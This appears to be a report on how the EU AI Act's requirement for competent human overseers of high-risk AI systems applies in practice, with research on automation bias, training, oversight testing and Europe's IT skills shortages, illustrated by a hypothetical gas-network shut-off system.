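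Formal authority to override a system may not be enough. A gas controller who has to justify every unnecessary shutdown to management, but never has to justify accepting a recommendation, takes a personal risk by overriding the system. Gaube and colleagues count willingness to act as part of an overseer's capability, alongside permissions and skill. They also warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

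Time limits how many recommendations an overseer can check properly. A controller who receives 240 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each, even with no breaks or other work. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the controller can check only 48 of them, or one in five. Training might make each check somewhat faster, but it will not provide the fivefold increase in speed needed to check them all.

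The Act has no explicit rule on how much time overseers must have. Corrêa and colleagues accept that a law with such a broad scope cannot set a fixed number of minutes, but they think it should have required sufficient time for the system in question. Their criticism of the wording is fair, but a market surveillance authority might read such a requirement into the "necessary support" that Article 26(2) requires, because a company that allows two minutes for a ten-minute check is not properly supporting its overseers.

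### One expert or a team?

So far the overseer has been a single person, but Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight often has to be the work of several. They first separate the task from its oversight. The task layer consists of the AI system, the people who work with it and the organisation around them. The oversight layer monitors all of this and intervenes when necessary. It usually has to consist of at least three layers itself:

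- Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs while there is still time to prevent harm.
- Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many outputs, and may lead to retraining the system or changing how people use it.
- Compliance oversight checks whether the system and its use meet the law and the firm's contracts, and can demand changes if they do not.

Each layer has different staff. In the hiring example, a hiring manager assesses individual applicants, a technician watches the system's overall performance, and compliance officers judge whether a reported problem concerns fairness. In air traffic control, controllers and their supervisors provide real-time oversight. Experienced controllers, safety engineers, AI developers and data scientists share systemic oversight, while auditors and safety assurance staff handle compliance.

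The least technical overseer in these examples is a person with diabetes wearing an insulin pump that adjusts the dose automatically, even during sleep. The patient watches for mistakes by comparing the displayed glucose trend with symptoms such as shaking or sweating, and can override a suggested dose or switch the automation off. Clinicians with advanced training and engineers at the manufacturer study the accumulated data and correct the settings or the software. A patient acting privately would not count as a deployer under the AI Act, so Article 26 would not apply. The example still suggests that some people can oversee a dangerous system in real time without being technical experts.

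The gas company could divide the work in the same way. Suppose the system wrongly closes a valve about once a week, always just after a cold night. Each controller sees one or two such errors a month, dismisses them, and has neither the data nor the time to study a month of logs. An engineer who reviews the logs from all shifts can find the connection with the weather and report it to the supplier, but cannot reopen a valve at three in the morning. Even a highly skilled person could not do both jobs at once, so the company needs both sets of skills.

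A firm may not need a separate employee for each layer of oversight, because Gaube and colleagues are describing roles, and one person can fill more than one. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report and then reports a recurring error contributes to two layers. In a small firm, one engineer might work some shifts in the control room and review the logs on other days. The provider can also do part of the systemic layer's work, since it has its own duty to monitor the system after the sale. That helps a firm without data scientists, provided its controllers notice and report problems.

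When the work is divided, two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other, as Gaube and colleagues found when they applied their framework to hiring. Every controller also needs to know enough about the other roles to recognise when to call the engineer. The framework is a way of planning and documenting oversight, and Gaube and colleagues devised its examples as illustrations, so they do not prove that a divided team catches more errors than a single expert would.

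The Act explicitly requires more than one person only for remote biometric matches, which two people must check. Under Article 14(5), in the text on the AI Act Service Desk, both need the necessary competence, training and authority, and the second repeats the work of the first. This gives the deployer another chance to catch a mistake but adds no new kind of skill, so a blurred photograph may mislead them both. Where the law exempts police or border authorities from the double check, Article 26(2) still requires a competent overseer.

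### How much technical skill is enough?

One argument for requiring overseers to have deep technical skill is that oversight exists largely to deal with risks the provider could not remove, some of which the provider may not have known about when it wrote the manual. A controller who has memorised the manual's list of limitations may not recognise one that is missing from it. Systems can also become less accurate as conditions change. If thousands of homes replace gas boilers with heat pumps, a model trained on the old pattern of demand may start reporting leaks that do not exist.

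Gaube and colleagues write that oversight increasingly requires technical skills specific to AI, such as understanding how models behave and how they fail. The need grows when several AI systems interact, because together they may behave in ways that nobody would predict from each one separately. Technical skill also gives a deployer some independence from its supplier. Without that skill, the gas company has to accept the supplier's account of why the product failed.

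These are good reasons to have technical experts somewhere in the arrangement, but much weaker reasons to put one on every shift. A gradual loss of accuracy shows up in weeks of data, which the systemic layer is meant to examine. The controller's immediate task is to judge whether the pressure in a particular pipe has really fallen, and a data scientist who has never worked on a gas network may be worse at that. A firm that read Article 26(2) as requiring AI engineers might replace the staff who know the gas network.

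Technical skill is also of limited use when the overseer cannot inspect the system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines recruitment software built on another company's large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It argues that recruiters should understand why a candidate received a certain score, so that they can detect errors and override the system. But the company that makes the model only has to give the software's provider general documentation. The detailed description of the model and its training is for the authorities. The recruiting firm is one step further removed from the model's maker than the software provider is, and a data scientist in its personnel department would have no better access than anyone else there.

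Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at the Université Grenoble Alpes whom Andrews interviewed, says that training overseers will be difficult if nobody can understand how the system reaches its decisions. Better methods for interpreting models might change this. Until then, the deployer may learn more by testing the system on known cases than by hiring somebody to study its design.

The balance changes with the system's speed and complexity. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be impossible for some systems of many interacting AI agents, and that these may need limits set before anyone uses them. The engineers who set and test those limits then do most of the overseeing, and they do need deep technical skill. For a system like the gas company's, where controllers have time to check a recommendation, the law's "necessary competence" is better read as thorough knowledge of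 the network, practical knowledge of the system and access to a technical expert. The next section takes up the empirical question of whether more skill of any kind makes people better at catching AI errors.

### AI literacy and the overseer's competence

Article 4 of the Act contains a more general duty that covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It concerns the AI literacy of a firm's staff and of others who use AI on its behalf. According to Data Protection Report's *AI literacy the Commission's pointers on building your programme* (2025), the Commission counts contractors, service providers and even clients among these others. At the gas company, Article 4 covers the controllers and also an accountant who drafts letters with a chatbot.

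The Digital Omnibus weakened this duty in July 2026. The 2024 wording, quoted in Whittaker's *AI literacy*, required firms to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". The new wording from the European Parliament and Council requires them to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and explicitly does not require them to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

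The old duty required only a firm's best efforts, but those efforts had to aim at a sufficient level. Now a firm must help its staff learn, and the Act sets no level for them to reach. Lawmakers explained that a strict duty did not suit every kind of firm and burdened smaller ones in particular. In exchange, the Commission and the member states must help firms comply, and the Commission must publish practical examples.

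The amendment did not change the duty to appoint competent overseers. Article 26(2) keeps its original wording in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the consolidated law of 27 July 2026. The new sentence about guarantees also refers only to "this obligation", meaning the one in Article 4. The *AI literacy workplace framework* from interface, which discusses the version of the amendment that negotiators provisionally agreed in May 2026, also concludes that firms with high-risk systems must still maintain human oversight and train the staff who operate those systems.

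The two duties also differ in that Article 4 covers what a firm does for its staff, whereas Article 26(2) covers whom it may choose for a particular job. The gas company has probably met its duty under Article 4 even if the accountant takes a course on AI and learns nothing. But once Article 26 applies, the company cannot lawfully choose an overseer who learned nothing from a course on the shut-off system.

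The weaker Article 4 does not give deployers a convincing argument for a lower overseer standard, even though Recital 91 describes an overseer's competence partly in terms of AI literacy. The recital still calls for an "adequate level" of literacy, and the amendment removed a required level only from Article 4's general duty.

Before the amendment, the European Commission advised in its *EU Commission AI literacy questions and answers* that general literacy measures might not be enough for high-risk systems. It suggested additional measures to teach employees how to handle such systems and avoid their risks, and warned that merely asking staff to read the instructions for use might be "ineffective and insufficient". That warning concerned Article 4, but it applies more strongly to an overseer, who may have to recognise when the instructions are wrong.

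The gas company already has a general duty to support its controllers' AI literacy, but the AI Act will not require it to assign a competent person to oversee its system until December 2027, when Article 26 starts to apply to that system.

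## Does more skill make oversight work?

Overseers who meet the legal standard of competence may still miss many of an AI system's mistakes. In most experiments, people who know a task well catch more AI errors than novices do, but they still miss a large share. General training about AI has had mixed results.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats error detection as a signal detection task. Psychologists use this framework for people who must pick out a signal from background noise, as a radar operator does. In oversight, the signal is an error by the AI system. Rejecting a wrong output is a hit, accepting one is a miss, and rejecting a correct output is a false alarm.

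In an invented example, a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. The overseer catches 60% of the errors (12, leaving 8 missed) and wrongly rejects 5% of the 980 correct outputs (49). If every caught error is corrected and every rejected correct output is replaced with a wrong one, 57 results are wrong after the review, compared with 20 before.

The review still reduces total harm if a missed error is more than about four times as harmful as an unnecessary override, because this overseer removes 12 errors and creates 49.

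An overseer can catch more errors either by becoming better at telling right outputs from wrong ones or simply by rejecting more of everything. Psychologists measure the ability to tell them apart with a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For the overseer above, d′ is about 0.25 + 1.64, or 1.9. Someone with the same d′ who was suspicious enough to catch 80% of errors would also reject about 14.5% of correct outputs. The table compares this person with two more skilled overseers.

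| Overseer | Errors found | Errors missed | Correct results overturned | Wrong results after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Original (60% hits, 5% false alarms) | 12 | 8 | 49 | 57 |
| More suspicious (80%, 14.5%) | 16 | 4 | 142 | 146 |
| More skilled (80%, 2%) | 16 | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Highly skilled (90%, 1%) | 18 | 2 | 10 | 12 |

The suspicious overseer finds four more errors than the original one but overturns 93 more correct results. Greater skill improves both figures, yet only the highly skilled overseer leaves fewer wrong results than the system would have produced alone. Because errors are so rare here, oversight reduces the number of wrong results only if the false-alarm rate is less than one forty-ninth of the hit rate. If only 2 outputs in 1,000 were wrong, it would have to be less than one 499th. A better AI system therefore needs a better overseer,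 at least if all mistakes are equally harmful.

Real overseers can do worse than the invented one. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after errors had been planted in some of the ratings. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, an overseer of the 1,000 outputs would find about 9 errors, miss 11 and overturn 98 correct results. The experts caught large errors more often, spotting 55% of ratings that were four points off but only 29% of those that were two points off.

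### Do people improve on the AI alone?

Research up to 2024 gave reasons to doubt that more skill makes oversight work. In a policy brief, ZEW researcher Walter (2023) cited an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants failed to identify and improve incorrect algorithmic recommendations. He concluded that people should oversee AI only in cases where there is proof that they prevent harm.

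Gaube and colleagues write that overseers can fail to detect wrong outputs or to intervene effectively, citing among other evidence a 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI combinations by Vaccaro and colleagues. According to In-Mind's research overview, *Human oversight of AI*, people working with an AI system rarely do better than the system alone, and they tend to make the results less accurate where the system exceeds human expertise.

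*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial published in 2024 that fits this pattern. Fifty physicians worked through up to six written cases, and half of the physicians had access to a large language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

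These results are less damaging to the AI Act than they may seem. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effective oversight. At the lowest level, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At the next, the person detects errors and decides whether to override them. At the most demanding level, called synergy, the person and system together do better than either alone. Oversight under Article 14 is meant to reduce risk, and an overseer who lowers average accuracy may still do that by stopping the few errors that would injure somebody.

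That defence works only if overseers catch the dangerous errors, and average accuracy does not show whether they do. Many newer experiments test this more directly by planting errors and counting how many people notice them.

### Experts and novices

Dratsch and colleagues compared 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience, in an experiment that the review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the clearest estimate of automation bias. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

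| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital with a system that rarely failed could not have used those scores to find its best overseers. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones, although they still got over half the cases wrong. Their advantage was probably skill, because general suspicion of the system should have made them do worse when the suggestions were right.

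In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. Greater skill may not explain the difference, since the radiographers also trusted AI less than the students did and may have resisted its advice in general.

Among 20 radiology residents in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, those at the higher of two training levels had less than a tenth of the odds of showing automation bias compared with those at the lower level. The effect is very large, but the sample was very small and the residents read written cases instead of images.

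Expertise helps outside medicine too. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave only a wrong label, the tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and the lay participants 75.5%. When the AI also gave written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly. A persuasive explanation may therefore cancel some of the advantage of expertise.

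Knowing the task and knowing AI tools may also have different effects. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

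Beginners in Python found and fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, and they rated their own proficiency, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, the result supports choosing overseers mainly for their knowledge of the work.

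Familiarity with AI did not protect people from wrong suggestions in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) either. Participants chose an answer, saw an AI suggestion that disagreed, and could then switch. People without AI experience switched to a wrong suggestion most often when it came with a text explanation (73.3% of the time), while experienced people did so most often when it came with a bar chart (59.0%). The experienced group was also slightly less willing to switch when the AI was right and they were wrong.

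Overseers often cannot tell when they are failing. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed a silent defect in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. If a firm tells its overseers to call an expert whenever they feel unsure, they will therefore fail to call one in many of the cases where they need help.

### What training has changed

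Comparisons between experts and novices cannot show that a course would turn novices into experts, since experts have years of practice and may have started with more aptitude. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) described the benefits of training overseers as inconsistent, and later studies have not settled whether training helps.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI literacy, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Between June and August 2025, each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For 22 of them, chosen at random, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

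The physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with faulty ones.

According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The average probably understates the harm from a faulty recommendation that a physician read, because some physicians did not consult ChatGPT and half the recommendations in the faulty group were sound.

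The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect physicians from being misled by bad advice. It cannot show whether, or how much, the training helped, because every participant had taken the course.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian secondary-school pupils to read either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. The pupils then solved eight mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

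The longer text made pupils more suspicious of the recommendations but did not clearly make them better at judging them. Pupils who read it rejected 51% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 44% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 37% of the correct recommendations, compared with 19%, a statistically significant difference.

When the pupils rejected a wrong recommendation, they often chose another wrong answer. Across both groups, they accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations, replaced 33% with another wrong answer, and replaced only 15% with the right one. General knowledge of AI may lead overseers to doubt an output, but they need knowledge of the task to replace it with a better one.

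A longer course with practical exercises had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. In the workshop, they predicted whether a prompt would work, evaluated the AI's answer and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, all the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot, using suggested prompts that sometimes left out important information.

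After accepting a poor prompt, pupils from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the control group. They also judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final scores were modestly higher. Both groups accepted good prompts at similar rates, which suggests the workshop had not simply made pupils more suspicious in general.

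However, the school assigned whole classes to the groups according to the timetable, not at random. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, which could have made the remaining group stronger or weaker. The study also measured behaviour only two days after the workshop. It gives some support to training that includes practice in checking answers, but a school workshop is very different from work in a control room.

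Feedback may be a useful part of training. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of the first three tasks before the next three. The share of silent defects participants fixed rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice with the tasks and the software may explain some or all of the improvement.

### What interfaces, workload and incentives have changed

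For a firm deciding how to spend its money, the interface may matter as much as the training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later physician trial that tested this with 72 participants, all of whom had AI training. Half saw only ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The score was based on ratings by three language models from different families.

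The physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had AI training, so training cannot explain the difference. The trial does not separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The light could also mislead physicians if all three models made the same mistake.

Other additions to the screen have helped less. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants looked for errors in the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an earlier study in which biased AI predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations,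 their accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why both error rates matter in such studies. The AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials, and participants overrode it in 30.5%. About two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. From one version of the interface to the other, the share of correct advice that people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. People had become more willing to follow the AI but no better at judging it, and a study that measured only how often they followed correct advice would have reported an improvement.

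These differences may have arisen because the traffic light gave physicians new evidence about whether a recommendation was right, while the other displays mostly presented the same system's work in more detail. Programmers also readily noticed defects when a failed check exposed them, which fits this explanation. If it is correct, a second sensor reading on the gas controller's screen would help more than a longer account of the AI's reasoning. The supplier would usually have to add that reading.

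#### Time and attention

Evidence on workload is weaker because these experiments did not randomly assign workloads. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Longer checking may have helped them find defects, but fixing a defect also takes time. Puppart and Aru's pupils who took longer over wrong recommendations tended to accept fewer of them, but those who took longer over correct ones also tended to reject more. Extra time may therefore make people more critical but not always more accurate.

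Attention can fade quickly when the system works well. In the programming experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. A user of AI tools they interviewed described the same tendency: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

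An overseer can also rely too little on the system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes a long-standing trade-off in work with automated systems between automation bias and doing everything oneself. A controller who recalculates every recommendation might catch more errors, but would soon run out of time, and the company would gain little from the system.

#### Overseers who know the AI is biased

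The largest experiment here, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, concerns discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or loan twelve times. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others received them from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men.

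The researchers told the professionals with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to each characteristic. They were still as likely to follow its advice as the other group was to follow the fair AI. Gaudeul and colleagues put the figure at 55% of cases in an account of the study. Somebody picking at random between two applicants would agree with the AI about half the time, so 55% does not suggest that the professionals followed it blindly. But knowing about the bias does not seem to have led them to correct for it.

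The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. Italians and Germans tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. Overseers could override fair recommendations to suit this preference, and these false alarms were themselves discriminatory.

Incentives may have influenced the professionals' decisions. They were paid according to how well their chosen applicants performed in a task or how much money those applicants returned, not for fairness. The generic AI also predicted performance more accurately than the fair one in the researchers' data, so following it could increase their pay. In later interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. All groups were paid in the same way, so the experiment did not test how they would have behaved under different incentives.

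Participants also asked for better guidance on when to override. Drawing on the study, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends such guidance, along with training, continuous monitoring and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. It describes individual oversight as insufficient without measures in the technology and the organisation. A recruiter who knows that a system favours men, for example, also needs an employer who wants them to act on that knowledge.

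### How using AI can erode skill

An overseer who is competent when appointed may not remain so. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work turns operators into supervisors and takes away the experience they need when the automation fails. More reliable automation leaves operators with less recent practice, yet they have to take over when something unusual has happened and the work is harder than normal.

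AI systems may add to the problem because they take over judgement as well as routine action. A gas controller who used to diagnose pressure drops several times a week might now do so only when the shut-off system seems wrong. Less practice makes errors harder to recognise, and a controller who accepts a wrong diagnosis may never learn it was wrong. Gaube and colleagues call this a dilemma because using AI can undermine the expertise needed to oversee it. They name reduced practice, missing feedback and automation bias among the causes.

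In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined the risk that doctors lose skill after working with AI. Their subjects were endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at several centres that had begun to use AI in colonoscopies. Doctors who come to rely on the software to point out suspicious tissue may search less well without it. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres could have contributed to its results, but it covered doctors in ordinary practice, which short laboratory experiments cannot reproduce.

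Programming offers similar but much weaker evidence. One interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues that "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". An interview can show that people notice such a loss but cannot measure it.

Bainbridge's argument complicates the case for choosing experienced overseers. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment presumably learned much of their skill by reading images without AI. Their successors may have as many years in the job but less practice working without it. Years of service would then be a poorer guide to competence, and firms would have to provide the practice that overseers used to get on the job.

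Gaube and colleagues call for deliberate investment in training and in maintaining skills over the long term. A gas company could have its controllers run the network manually at set times, or practise on a simulator. During manual running, the company loses the benefits of the AI system, and a simulator is useful only if somebody keeps supplying it with realistic faults. Both cost money every year, unlike a one-time course.

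### How a regulator could test oversight

If neither training nor experience guarantees that overseers catch errors, a market surveillance authority needs another way to find out whether they do. While the AI Act was still a proposal, an article in The Parliament Magazine argued that the Act should require tests of human oversight. Article 26 of the final Act does not require deployers to measure how many errors their overseers catch.

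#### Checklists and logs

The easiest method is a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* gives examples of items, such as whether the overseer has learned about automation bias and had adequate training, and whether the system has a stop button. An inspector could check these in an afternoon and find a serious defect, such as a missing stop button, without running an experiment.

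A checklist can show that the conditions for oversight exist without showing whether anyone detects errors. The physicians in the 2025 trial could have ticked the box for training, since each had completed 20 hours of it. It is also not obvious when a checklist is complete. An authority could keep adding items on skills, working conditions and maximum shift length without learning how well the overseers perform.

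An authority could also look at the system's logs, which show how often overseers override the system and how quickly they approve its outputs. An approval every two seconds would be a strong sign that nobody is checking. But the authority could learn little from the number of overrides alone. The original overseer in the invented example rejected 61 outputs, of which 12 were wrong. Someone who rejected 61 outputs at random would have the same number of overrides but catch only about one error. To tell the two apart, the authority would have to find out which outputs were wrong.

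#### Planted errors and experiments

Experiments solve that problem because the tester knows the right answers. Overseers might monitor a system for a set period while the tester records which errors they detect and whether they override them correctly. The forced-error mode that Spain's AI agency recommends for training could also be used this way in a test environment. The tester would have to include correct outputs too, since otherwise an overseer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

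A small test gives only a rough estimate of a controller's skill. If a controller catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. With 120 of 200, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%. Checking 200 errors at ten minutes each would take more than 33 hours, not counting time spent on any correct outputs included in the test. A company could pool the results of several controllers to get a better estimate for the group, but it would then know less about each person.

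Tests can also mislead by making errors too common. Half of the recommendations in Puppart and Aru's experiment were wrong, as were 12 of the last 40 suggestions in the mammography experiment. At work, a controller may see hundreds of correct outputs before a wrong one. Someone who knows they are being tested and expects errors is likely to pay closer attention than on an ordinary night shift. Planting errors at a realistic rate of 2% would reduce this problem, but the tester would need 1,000 outputs to include 20 errors.

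*How to Test for Compliance* adds that such studies require specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and that their results may not carry over to other settings. It is unclear how often a firm should repeat a test, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. Skills can erode, which is a reason to repeat it even without such changes. For some goals, testers may not agree on the right answers. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, so the same override may count as a hit under one definition and a false alarm under another.

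The paper suggests combining the methods by running an experiment where a checklist leaves the result unclear. The work could also follow the Act's division of duties. The provider could test its interface with typical users and publish the users' hit and false-alarm rates, and the deployer could run a shorter test with its own staff. The provider's results would show whether people can oversee the system under reasonable conditions, but not whether the gas company's controllers do so on an understaffed night shift.

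Smaller firms would find even the shorter test hard to design. *How to Test for Compliance* warns that without concrete standards, such firms will remain unsure whether they comply, and almost any arrangement could pass because a firm can justify it after the fact. An agreed set of test cases, which a supplier could deliver with its system, would help with both problems. The gas company could run them during its regular training and show the authority how many real and false leaks its controllers had recognised, along with their course certificates.

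## Do firms have people with these skills?

Most small firms in the European Union employ no IT specialist, and more than half of the firms that try to hire one have trouble doing so. Many will probably struggle to find overseers for high-risk AI systems too, but the official figures do not show whether they will. The figures cover IT staff and general digital skills, whereas a gas company's overseer must above all know the gas network.

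### AI use and IT staff by size of firm

About 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, according to a survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The table's figures on AI use come from *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an article by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry. Most of the figures on IT specialists come from *IT sector in focus* (Hurley, Sostero and colleagues, 2026), a report for the EU's agency on living and working conditions. The last row comes from Euronews (2025).

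| Share of firms | Small (10–49 employees) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI, 2025 | 17.0% | 30.4% | 55.0% |
| Employed IT specialists, 2023 | 14.0% | 43.0% | 78.4% |
| Tried to recruit IT specialists, 2023 | 6.2% | 20.2% | 51.9% |
| Had difficulty, among those that tried | 53.4% | 59.2% | 68% |

Large firms most often report difficulty hiring IT specialists, perhaps because they have more vacancies and one hard-to-fill post is enough for a firm to be counted. Small firms rarely look for IT specialists. More of them used AI in 2025 than employed a specialist in 2023, so unless hiring has risen sharply since, some run AI systems without anyone on staff whose main job is IT.

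The shortage varies widely by country. According to Hurley and colleagues, 78% of companies in an Italian survey could not find candidates with the necessary skills in 2025. In Spain, only 30% of employers had difficulty hiring IT specialists in 2023, and Finland had too many people in most IT occupations. The shortage has also eased. Vacancies in the information and communication sector fell from a peak of 4.3% of filled posts in 2022 to 2.2% in the third quarter of 2025.

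Most vacancies are in capitals and other large cities, but the market can be tighter in poorer regions. In Basilicata, in southern Italy, the ratio of vacancies to filled posts is more than three and a half times the usual ratio. Firms that run fixed infrastructure, such as a gas network, cannot relocate it to where specialists live. Remote work solves part of the problem, since an engineer can study a month of system logs from home, but some staff still have to work near the valves.

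The gap looks larger when measured against the EU's target of 20 million employed IT specialists by 2030, about 10% of all employment. The European Commission's *2026 State of the Digital Decade package* (2026) puts their share in 2025 at 5%, and Misheva (2026), in *State of the Digital Decade 2026*, puts their number at 10.5 million. Hurley and colleagues expect the EU to miss its target by some 5 million. This shortfall is the difference between a forecast and a political goal, so it does not mean that employers will have 5 million vacancies.

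### What firms say about missing skills

Eurostat also asks firms that do not use AI why they do not. In 2025, the most common answer was a lack of relevant expertise, and the commonly cited figure is about 70%. The AI Council at BCCI explains that this is 70.31% of the firms that had considered using AI, which made up only 11.1% of all firms surveyed. Firms that cited a lack of expertise were 7.76% of all firms.

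In *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, Markeviciute (2026) reports that 10.51% of medium-sized firms and 10.32% of large ones cited a lack of expertise. Both figures are above the overall average, so the share among small firms must be below it. That lower share is weak evidence that small firms have the expertise. Medium-sized firms in Denmark, Germany and Finland cited a lack of expertise most often, although Denmark and Finland are among the leaders in AI use. A firm probably notices that it lacks expertise when it starts planning a project, and fewer small firms get that far. A study of the euro area described in Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) found that smaller firms were more likely to consider AI irrelevant to their work, and that a lack of skills was the most common barrier among firms that used AI sparingly or not at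 all.

Figures for particular industries are less complete. data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* reports that 34% of electricity and other utility companies used AI in 2025, well above the average. The OECD's *AI and skills* reports that about 40% of employers in manufacturing and finance see skills as a barrier. The survey asked all employers whether a lack of skills had ever been a barrier, so the figure is best read in that sense, although the OECD describes these employers as non-adopters giving their main reason for not adopting AI.

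Manufacturers that use AI mostly buy it. According to Inzonex's *How EU manufacturers use AI*, about 6% of manufacturers used ready-made commercial software in 2024 and fewer than 2% developed AI themselves. If they buy high-risk systems in the same way, they will be deployers who depend on a supplier's instructions, and few will have staff who have built one.

Smaller firms also do little to prepare the people they have. The OECD's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce* surveyed more than 5,000 small and medium-sized firms in seven countries in late 2024. Half of the firms not using generative AI named a lack of employee skills as a barrier. Among those using it, a third or fewer were training staff, setting internal guidelines or looking into the legal questions.

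The same survey found that 39% of the firms that used generative AI and had a skills gap thought the technology helped to fill it. Chatbots are seldom high-risk systems, but firms might buy high-risk systems for the same reason. For example, a small gas distributor that cannot find enough experienced controllers might buy a shut-off system, but it would then need experienced controllers to oversee the system.

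### What the figures leave out

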